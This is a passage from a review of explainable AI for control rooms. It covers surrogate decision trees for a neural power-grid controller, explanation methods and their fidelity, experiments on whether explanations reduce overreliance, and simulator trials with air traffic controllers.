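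Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report that comparison, but their description of the tree allows an estimate. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and recommends action 147. Always choosing action 147 would therefore differ from the tree in at most 10.4% of samples and match the network in at least 67.9%. The other 99 leaves add at most 10.4 percentage points of agreement with the network.

The top-three figure is even less informative, because the tree ranks the actions in the same order for every state within a leaf. To reach 99.9% overall, the large leaf's top three actions must include the network's first choice in at least 89.5% of all states. An operator could do as well in those states with a fixed list of three actions.

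Both estimates assume that the test states reach this leaf as often as the recorded samples did, and that it is a true leaf. The published drawing shows only the first three of the tree's 18 levels, and if the tree splits again below it, the fixed action could do worse.

The survival results also suggest that a few actions account for most of the survival time. The tree and the forest matched the network at very different rates, but they survived 472,802 and 472,804 steps in total. Such a small difference would be surprising unless they behaved almost identically in the simulator. Running the same 100 episodes with a controller that can only take action 147 would show how much the rest of the tree contributes.

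The network was also a weak model to copy. At the end of training its entropy, a measure of indecision, was about 1.40, equivalent to an even choice among four actions. It survived 64% of the steps, compared with 78% for the tree. Other researchers have done much better on 14-substation test grids, although with longer episodes and different rules. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports 91.8% for a carefully tuned PPO controller and 98.4% for one that searches through simulated sequences of actions. It is unknown whether a tree with 100 leaves could reproduce either of those controllers.

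### Readable reasons that are not the network's

Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance to find out which inputs each controller relies on. This method shuffles the values of one input across many states and measures how much worse the model does. For the network, the most important input was the loading of line 11, and the most important group was line loadings. For both imitators, the most important input was the busbar to which element 8 was connected, and the most important group was connections.

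The tree's rules are therefore easy to read and often produce the network's recommendation, but they don't describe how the network reaches it. A tree can match the network in this way because the inputs on a grid are related. In the export example, a rule about flow reproduced a model that never used the flow measurement. Connections help determine line loadings and also reflect the controller's earlier actions. If the network has just moved an element to another busbar, the next state shows the new connection, and a tree trained only to predict the next action can use that connection in its prediction. Nobody has tested whether that happened here.

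Suppose an operator reads the rule "element 8 is on busbar 1, so reconfigure substation 8" as the network's reason. The load on line 11 then rises from 0.86 to 1.10 of its limit while every connection stays the same. The network may well change its advice, but the operator can't tell that from the rule. Dmitruka and Freivalds similarly warn that rules about connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. They also advise caution with permutation importance when inputs are correlated. Shuffling one input creates impossible grid states, so the exact ranking of inputs is uncertain.

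They see some advantage in the change of inputs, because operators already think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar. This makes the tree easier to understand but no more faithful to the network. An engineer who wanted a more faithful tree could withhold the connections and let it use only line loadings. Zetto and colleagues found that a search-based controller did at least as well with line loadings alone as with fuller data, so the loadings can be enough to run this grid. Without the connections as inputs, the tree might agree with the network less often, but its rules could no longer refer to them.

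The rules also don't show the line loadings that follow an action, so an operator would need a power-flow calculation to predict an overload. In one episode the tree pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit and still completed all three weeks, because the simulator tolerates brief overloads. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore want independent safety checks around the tree, including checks for further failures and a conservative fallback.

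### Using the readable model instead

The mismatch in reasons no longer matters if the tree itself gives the advice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the best-known case for this approach.

Rudin argues that any explanation short of the model itself must be wrong somewhere, and Rao later proved this for explanations simpler than the model. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees with a model "might use completely different features", as happened with the grid tree. With a surrogate, the engineer also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. People often have information that the model lacks. A grid operator may know, for example, that a crew is working near a line. If the model is readable, the operator can see that its rules don't account for the crew and adjust for that, but an opaque model's recommendation doesn't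 show whether the crew was taken into account.

The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs. Part of the evidence comes from a project that used free-text trouble tickets and records of cables dating back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful inputs.

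Such models take more work to build. One way to train a readable tree is to minimise

(share of examples misclassified) + λ · (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best tree by this measure is computationally hard, and a domain expert has to construct meaningful inputs first. Rudin considers this effort worthwhile to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

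Rudin also suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require suppliers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. A grid company could adopt the weaker version in its own purchasing.

van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned controllers with a very simple rule on a 14-substation grid. When any line exceeds 0.95 of its limit, the rule simulates each of 133 switching actions one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. It completed every test episode, while PPO controllers completed 78.6% on average. The rule can also give a complete reason for each action, "this leaves the lowest peak loading of the 133 options", which an operator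 can check with a power-flow tool. It took about 370 milliseconds per decision against 2 for the neural network, a negligible delay when the grid moves in five-minute steps.

This result supports Rudin on a small grid, but it may not hold on a large one. Van der Sar and colleagues note that on test grids of 36 and 118 substations, engineers have to shorten the list of actions before they can simulate every action on it. The rule also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss an action whose benefit comes later. Real transmission grids are larger still, and a learned controller would be most useful there.

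### How much accuracy readable models lose

One reply to Rudin is that a company can keep an opaque model, if it is more accurate, and measure how much its explanations leave out. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose such a measure in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They add up the effects that the explanation assigns to each input and check how closely the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. They fit only an overall level, so a good result has to come from the explanation.

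SHAP reproduced the models best of the four methods compared on real datasets whose inputs are related, as they are on a grid. But the score is an average, like a surrogate's rate of agreement, so it doesn't show whether any single explanation is accurate.

Researchers still disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate, partly, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes, because they have no objective measure of interpretability. Recent comparisons show that much depends on how readable a model has to be:

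- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The "interpretability tax" it identifies is time, since models that optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train.
- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) came within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart on 55 datasets. Each prediction is a weighted average of past examples, and the user can see the weights. A neural network still determines which examples count as similar, however.
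- *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network with interpretable components that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all its datasets, so those simpler models did lose accuracy. It finds its components with sparse autoencoders, which can produce equally sensible-looking components from a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues found.

The models that nearly close the accuracy gap in the last two comparisons are harder to read than a short list of rules. All three comparisons also use tables of separate examples, so their accuracy figures are little help in predicting how errors build up when a model controls a grid. Each action changes the grid the controller must act on five minutes later, and one poor action can lead to a worse state and then to another poor action.

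The few results from energy control are mixed. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), a neural agent managing a battery in simulation outperformed the decision trees trained to copy it. This is the opposite of the grid result, and is what one would expect if the agent had learned its task well. A copied tree still outperformed the building's existing control policy, so the owner could get part of the improvement from a fully transparent controller.

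Trees also quickly become unreadable as they get deeper. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) points out that a complete tree grows exponentially with its depth. A complete tree with 18 levels of conditions would have 262,144 leaves. The grid tree has only 100 because most of its branches stop early. To follow any one decision, an operator would have to read at most 18 conditions, and usually fewer.

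Even then, the operator would know from the rule only which conditions led to the advice, not why those connections make it a good idea to reconfigure substation 8. An explanation in terms of power flow would have to name the line at risk and show how the action relieves it.

### Explanations from limits and forecasts

Some controllers make this easier because they work from an explicit list of limits. *Model predictive control* is a widely used method of this kind. At each step, the controller takes the current state and a forecast, and solves

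minimise the total cost over the next H steps, subject to the physical equations and the operating limits

A model predictive controller carries out only the first action of its solution, then solves the problem again at the next step with fresh measurements. The reason for that action may be a forecast, which an explanation based only on current readings can't include. For example, a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C may start cooling now because the forecast sunshine would otherwise bring it to 28 °C in three steps.

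*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) builds explanations for such controllers from three kinds of evidence. The first is a diagram of physical effects, such as "sunshine raises temperature". The second is the set of multipliers that the optimisation program returns with its solution. A multiplier measures how much the total cost would fall if the program relaxed a limit slightly. If the limit on a power line had a multiplier of €30 per megawatt, for example, one more megawatt of capacity would save about €30. A limit that the solution does not reach has a multiplier of zero. The third is a statistical search for delayed effects in past data, such as heating that starts two hours after the outdoor temperature drops.

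The method checks possible reasons in a fixed order, starting with safety limits and ending with historical patterns, and reports the first one the evidence supports. To test a limit, the method removes it from the problem and solves again. If the action changes and the predicted state then breaks the limit, the limit was a reason for the action. This is a strong test of fidelity because it reruns the program that made the decision. A language model then turns the findings into text.

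In the paper's example, the heating came on at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME's explanation was that the current and outside temperatures were low. The new method's explanation was that the greenhouse would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below "the minimum safety constraint (18°C)". A grower can check that forecast and would learn more from it than from LIME's explanation. But the paper's full description of the greenhouse lists 18 °C as the lower edge of the comfort range and 14 °C as the hard safety limit. The new explanation therefore gives the right mechanism but overstates the danger, which could matter to someone deciding whether to override the controller.

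Software scored each explanation by how closely its meaning and facts matched a reference written by people. The new method scored 0.478 out of 1 for the greenhouse, against 0.311 for LIME. It also led in a building (0.394 against 0.225) and a chemical plant (0.406 against 0.356). Because these scores depend on resemblance to a human account, they partly measure plausibility.

Naagarajan and colleagues report that adjusting the thresholds for each site raised the building's score from 0.394 to 0.894 and the chemical plant's to 0.880. Elsewhere they state that the building loses at most 1% with another site's thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in its score.

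A second score, which the paper calls faithfulness, measures the share of statements that the current state or the multipliers support. It was only 0.312 for the greenhouse, 0.000 for the building and 0.092 for the chemical plant. Naagarajan and his co-authors argue that a correct statement about a forecast fails this test because the forecast event hasn't happened yet. That objection is fair, but it leaves the written text without a good automatic test of fidelity. They also found that, although the method's main purpose was to explain preventive actions, it often mislabeled them as reactions to current conditions, with an error rate of up to 45% in the greenhouse.

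Seven experts (four control engineers, two psychologists and a mathematician) rated the explanations on a five-point scale. Their average ratings were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. They agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy. They were more consistent when comparing the new method directly with LIME, choosing the new method 68% of the time for identifying the root cause and 62% for supporting a decision. The new method is probably better than LIME, but it is uncertain by how much, and none of the raters were plant operators.

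The method needs access to an optimisation problem, and a neural grid controller doesn't have one. It maps measurements to actions without a list of limits that an engineer could remove one at a time. Switching to an optimising controller may not be practical, because choosing among all possible grid connections is a very hard optimisation problem, which is largely why researchers turned to learned controllers.

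An engineer can still simulate what would happen without the neural controller's action. If the simulation shows line 11 reaching 1.1 times its limit within 20 minutes, the operator has a good reason to act that other tools can confirm. But this doesn't show how the network chose the action, because it might have recommended the same switching with line 11 at half its limit.

### Attribution scores tested with power flow

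*XRL-LLM* (2026) uses physics to test attribution scores for a neural controller. The controller keeps voltages within limits on a simulated local network with 33 connection points, called buses. Its inputs are the 33 voltages and the settings of four devices, and it chooses among nine actions, such as switching on a bank of capacitors to raise the voltage nearby. SHAP gives each of the 37 inputs an attribution score, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, turns the three highest scores into an explanation for the operator.

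GPT-4o-mini also marked the explanations. It gave them 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.09 for sentences from fixed templates and 2.46 for the raw scores. No operators took part. In another test, the researchers added background about the network's layout, devices and voltage limits to the language model's prompt. The average mark rose from 2.80 to 4.23, although the background contained no new information about how the controller had made its decision. The high marks therefore mostly reflected general knowledge of power systems, which makes an explanation more plausible and perhaps more useful, but no more faithful.

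The power-flow test is better evidence of fidelity because it avoids the impossible states that arise from changing one measurement alone. The researchers take a bus whose voltage has a high SHAP score, change the load there to bring the voltage closer to normal, and recalculate the whole network. If the controller then picks a different action, they count the score as faithful. The controller changed its action in 52% of cases under light load, 81% under critical load and 66% overall.

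Even the 0.81 is hard to interpret. Changing one load also shifts the other voltages, so the controller may have responded to a different bus from the one in the explanation. When the network is under stress, a change at almost any bus might alter the advice. Repeating the test with randomly chosen buses would give a baseline. The researchers repeated it with two other methods in place of SHAP, and the overall rates were 0.53 for LIME and 0.46 for slopes, compared with 0.65 for SHAP, so SHAP's choice of buses seems to carry some information about the controller.

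A power engineer could find errors that the language-model judge might miss. The paper's methods section places the tap changers, which adjust voltage at a transformer, at buses 6 and 28, but its results section describes one at bus 0. The paper also describes bus 24 as downstream of bus 17 and gives a model explanation in which capacitors at bus 24 support the low voltage at bus 17. In the standard layout of this 33-bus test network, the two buses are on separate branches, so capacitors at one would do little for the other. The explanation reads well and names real equipment, but anyone with the network diagram could see that it is wrong.

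## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

An operator who has to clear an overload may have no time to compare an explanation with the network diagram. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with a model's advice, and many of these test whether an explanation makes people more likely to notice when the advice is wrong. Most took place outside control rooms, with people judging hotel reviews, loan applications or medical images.

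### How the experiments work

In the usual design, some participants decide alone, some see a model's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. The participant always makes the final decision, and the experimenters know the right answer to every case. To isolate the effect of the explanation, experimenters have to compare participants who see it with those who see only the recommendation. Comparing them with participants who decide alone measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation.

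Some of the recommendations are wrong, by accident or by design. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of wrong recommendations that people accept. An explanation that helps people catch errors has to lower overreliance without increasing underreliance.

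Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch the model's errors. Suppose controllers look at 100 recorded pairs of aircraft and say whether each pair will come closer than 5 miles. They get 70 right on their own, and a model gets 80 right. The table gives invented results for controllers who see the model's answers.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
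| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 72 | 78 |

With the explanation, controllers accept the model's answer more often (86 times instead of 68) and make six more correct decisions, but overreliance also rises from 40% to 70%. They have become more willing to agree with the model, whether it is right or wrong, which helps as long as the model is usually right. In unusual traffic, the model might be right in only 20 cases out of 40. At the same acceptance rates, controllers would then make 27 correct decisions with the advice alone and 24 with the explanation.

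Scoring each decision by its outcome can also be unfair to the person. A grid operator might accept advice based on a sound wind forecast, and then get less wind than predicted. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard *outcome-graded reliance*, and it would count the operator as having relied too much on the system. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which judges the decision by whether the system or the person was more likely to be right, given the information available at the time. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an uncertain person makes a good decision by following the system, even when it turns out to be wrong. An incident investigator would need this second standard, but applying it requires estimating how well the operator would have done alone.

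### Cheaper to check than to solve

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. For some problems, a solution may take exponentially long to find but can be checked quickly. Following a route already drawn through a maze, for example, is much faster than finding one.

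Suppose a system recommends diverting a flight around a thunderstorm and a closed military area, and draws the route on the map. The controller can see whether the route enters the closed area. If the system instead lists attribution scores, such as 0.5 for the storm, 0.3 for the closed area and 0.2 for the wind, the controller learns what influenced the choice. But a route that clipped the corner of the closed area could have similar scores, so the controller would still have to plot the route to check it.

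The saving is easy to work out. Let s be the time needed to solve a case alone, c the time needed to check an answer, and p the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks first, and solves the case only when the answer fails, spends on average

c + (1 − p) · s

which is less than s whenever c is less than p · s. If working out a diversion takes 180 seconds, tracing one takes 20, and the system is right 80% of the time, the average falls to 56 seconds. Reading a list of scores may also take 20 seconds, but it settles nothing, so a careful controller spends 200 seconds in all. A hurried one will be tempted to skip the checking and accept.

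An explanation often lets people verify only part of an answer. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have an exit. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit is little help here, and they expect people to benefit only if the system draws the shortest path to all three. Grid operators face the same difficulty when judging whether a switching action is better than its alternatives. A display could list the highest line loading after each of the five actions the system ranks highest, and operators could confirm all five figures with a power-flow tool, but the list might still omit a better action.

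Explanations that describe the model's reasoning can also reveal errors if the reason is obviously absurd. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare for two reasons. A model can be wrong for a credible reason, so the explanation falsely reassures people. It can also be right for a reason that looks wrong, as the wind model was when it gave weight to the area's load, and people may then reject good advice.

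Fok and Weld tabulated 29 decision tasks from earlier studies to support their argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. People working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published. Many of the 24 tasks also concerned human behaviour, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which no explanation could have settled. Aircraft and power flows are more predictable, so an explanation could help someone in a control room verify more.

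Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it helps a person check the model's answer. A controller can confirm how a turn changes the closest approach between two aircraft, whether or not the model used that geometry. Fok and Weld limit this claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do. Controllers and operators would use the same system for years, so they need that knowledge too.

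### Experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort directly, in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated adviser suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

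In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance, and the small ones were easy enough to solve without it. In large mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When the same path was given in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, because following the words was hard work. When the path was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

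These results suggest that people don't inevitably defer to a machine that provides explanations. Participants put in more effort when checking was easy or when more was at stake. A controller has much more at stake than 50 cents, but also has other aircraft to watch, and every second spent checking takes attention away from them.

The percentages are weak evidence about professionals, since the participants needed no special knowledge and were paid about $4 for 20 minutes. The explanations were also unusually helpful, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Errors in a drawn flight path are almost as easy to see if the map shows everything the aircraft must avoid, but attribution scores contain no visible error when the model is wrong. The maze experiments therefore support only explanations that make the model's errors visible.

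### What the averages show

Researchers pool the results of separate experiments to see how people and models perform across many tasks. They usually express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 0.5 medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for studies of generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks and is the only one of the three that isolates the effect of the explanations.

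| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Haag, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | – |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice only | – | – | 0.09 |

Advice clearly helps people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The newer result agrees, with almost entirely different studies and much more capable models. Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results included a test of the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on far fewer results than the 0.53.

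The 2024 analysis found that people and models together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the model to begin with (0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (−0.54). The analysis cites a study in which people used a model that was 73% accurate on two tasks. In recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. This is encouraging for controllers and grid operators as long as they remain better than the system at the decisions in question.

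Explanations hardly affected these figures. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and the difference was not significant. Haag's effect of 0.09 would move a participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest it was 0.28. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

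*AutoAnalysis* reports a more favourable result, that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. But those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. Haag compares explained with unexplained advice, which is better evidence of what an explanation adds. Neither analysis shows whether explanations help people catch errors, because both pool overall performance, which can improve while overreliance gets worse.

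A small average effect may also hide conditions in which explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (0.30), although the uncertainty ranges from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

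If feedback does matter, operators get only limited feedback from the outcomes of their decisions. A controller who accepts a suggested turn soon sees that the two aircraft stayed apart, but not whether they would have stayed apart without it. A grid operator may never learn that an accepted switching action left the grid unable to survive a further failure, because that failure usually doesn't happen. During training, a simulator can provide the missing feedback by running each case both ways.

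### Factory workers and radiologists

The pooled results don't establish whether professionals use explanations better than laypeople, though they may, since they have knowledge to check them against. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the gap was the same (−0.23) for experts and non-experts. *AutoAnalysis*, however, found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants.

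*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which professionals did tasks from their own work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All saw a quality score from a model, and about half also saw a heat map of the suspicious area. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

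| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result is among the best evidence that explanations help. With the heat map, workers followed more good advice, caught more errors and took no longer, and they slightly outperformed the model, which scored 95.6%. The radiologists also became more accurate, but they caught fewer of the model's errors, as the controllers did in the invented table. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains partly to experts overruling more wrong predictions, but only the factory workers did so.

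The figures for errors come from very few images. Judging by its accuracy, each model made about five errors in each experiment. The number the radiologists overruled therefore fell from roughly 2.9 of five to 2.5, and a different set of X-rays might have reversed that change.

The verification argument plausibly explains the difference. When a heat map highlights part of a board, a worker can see whether a component is missing or the board is fine and the model has reacted to dust. A highlighted shadow on a lung still takes judgement to interpret. Laypeople who did the same factory task gained almost as much from the heat map as the workers did (6.3 percentage points against 7.7), which suggests that ease of checking mattered more than expertise.

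*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies across medicine, also found uneven results. Clinicians with AI were favoured over clinicians alone in 76 of 87 comparisons, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

These professionals resemble control room staff in that they were experienced, averaging more than 13 years in both groups, and had only seconds for each case. But each image was static and unaffected by earlier decisions. A controller's decision changes the traffic for the next decision, and the controller has to follow the radio and radar while reading an explanation, so only trials with working controllers and operators can show whether the factory result holds in control rooms. Most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also had no use for an explanation once they agreed with an advisory, and someone who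 reads explanations only after disagreeing will not use them to catch an error that looks right at first.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Explanations can also teach experts something new. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

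Instead of testing for concepts that a person had chosen, the researchers searched for ones that nobody had named. They represented each as a direction v in the network's internal activity and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it leaves few entries that are not zero, which keeps out irrelevant information. The search also used the continuations that AlphaZero considers before it moves, so a concept could describe a plan lasting several moves.

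Many such directions would be useless to a person, so the researchers kept a concept only if another AI agent with no prior knowledge of it could learn it and use it on a task. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. The researchers then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again with other positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where they are already attacking, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated such plans. Because the study only compared four players before and after, practice may account for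 part of the gain. The study still shows that an opaque network can hold knowledge that experts lack but can learn from examples.

A grid company could try something similar in training. Engineers might extract a switching pattern from a strong controller, test it in a power-flow simulator, and show operators a dozen situations where it works. The controller would have to be better than the operators in those situations, as the chess program undoubtedly was better than the players. The network that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained was too weak to be worth learning from.

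The grandmasters had time to study and did not have to decide whether to accept a doubtful recommendation, so the experiment did not measure overreliance. This kind of learning could still help people judge recommendations. An operator who already knows why a switching pattern relieves a certain line has less to work out when an advisory proposes it, and is more likely to notice when the pattern doesn't fit.

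## Simulator trials with air traffic controllers and pilots

Only a few research teams have tested explanations on controllers and pilots, who are hard to recruit and can usually spare a few hours at most. Several of the main trials come from projects under SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, the controllers and pilots in these trials could have solved each problem without help, and they often had a solution in mind before they saw the system's.

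### Advice that matches the controller's habits

Two controllers may resolve the same conflict differently, and both solutions may be safe. One might turn the first aircraft and leave 6 miles between them, while the other turns the second and leaves 10. *Conformance* is how closely an advisory matches the solution the expert would have chosen. In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers showed sixteen controllers replays of their own past solutions, disguised as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match their habits, and responded to it faster.

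An advisory that matches the controller's own solution needs little explanation because the controller already knows the reasons for it. But a system that always proposes what the controller would have done can't correct the controller's mistakes. Designers therefore expect explanations to help most when the advice differs from the expert's own solution.

Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this expectation in the MAHALO project and reported the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022). They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden but discarded two people's data because of errors. The remaining 18 controllers in Italy averaged 21 years of experience, and the 14 in Sweden averaged about 17.

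Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The conflicts came from six traffic situations, each shown six times and rotated on the screen so that controllers would not recognise the repeats. In each conflict, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to reach the same point at the same time. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever it detected a conflict.

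The proposed headings came from three models. The personal model imitated the individual controller, and the group model imitated the whole group. The third model, which the researchers called optimal, used reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart while diverting them as little as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

The researchers also varied how much the screen showed about each advisory. The plainest display drew only a line for the new heading. A fuller one added a diagram with the unsafe headings in red. The fullest also gave a short text that included the model's target for the closest point of approach. Every controller saw all nine combinations of model and display in two traffic situations, A and B.

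The extra information had no significant main effect. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably as the display showed more. One reason may be that they could often work out the separation without the extra information. The simulator's tools followed those of a real control centre in Maastricht and included one for verifying separation.

Conformance did have significant effects, but they were inconsistent.

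| Simulation | Separation the optimal model aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, situation A | 6.6 miles | Optimal |
| Italy, situation B | 7.7 miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, situation A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimal |
| Sweden, situation B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

In the first row, controllers preferred the optimal model's advice to advice based on their own habits. Flaws in the personal models may explain this. Westin and colleagues had planned to train a neural network for each controller but did not have enough data, so they built the personal models from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers had no firm pattern for a model to match. Across six repetitions of the same conflict, they varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two aircraft.

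The optimal model also behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it advised a small turn 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden its advice came after more than 90 seconds and was meant to leave a wider gap between aircraft. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of conformance from the effects of timing and safety margin.

### Why a clearer display can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues found a more informative pattern when they split the controllers into two halves by how much separation each usually left between aircraft. One half's usual separation was closer to the optimal model's target than the other's.

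In the example of the two airliners on crossing routes, a clearer display can lead the controller to accept less of the advice. Suppose the system recommends turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left, which gives a closest approach of 10.6 miles. A controller who usually leaves about 8 miles and sees only the heading line judges the turn safe and accepts it. If the screen also shows the target of 10.6 miles, the same controller can see that the turn is larger than he or she would make, and may reduce it to 10 degrees, which gives 8.0 miles.

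The data partly fit this account. In Italian situation B, with the fullest display, the median change to the model's proposed separation was zero for controllers with habits close to the target and 2.57 miles for those with more distant habits. In Swedish situation B, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both groups reduced the separation. But in Italian situation A, controllers with more distant habits agreed with the advice more than the others did when they saw only the heading line. With the target on the screen they agreed less than the others, but this second difference was not significant.

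The split produced small groups and many comparisons. Seven measures, three displays and four simulated situations give 84 tests, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven did, and in ten of them the controllers with habits closer to the target responded more favourably. Chance alone would not readily produce that result, but the measures overlap, and the cutoff sometimes separated controllers with very similar habits. In Italian situation B, a controller within 1.0 mile of the target counted as close and one 1.1 miles away counted as distant.

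The displayed separation target was a faithful but partial explanation of the advice, because it was one of the numbers that determined it. The optimal model treats other aircraft as if they repelled the one it is steering, and its learned part mainly adjusts the separation to aim for and how far ahead to look.

Westin and colleagues conclude that a display should help the user judge whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding will not always raise acceptance. However, they measured understanding by asking controllers whether they could understand why the system had suggested a solution, and those with more distant habits generally gave lower ratings when the display showed more. These controllers may have learned the system's target without seeing why a gap of 10.6 miles would be desirable. Asking them to predict the system's next advisory would have tested their understanding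 more directly.

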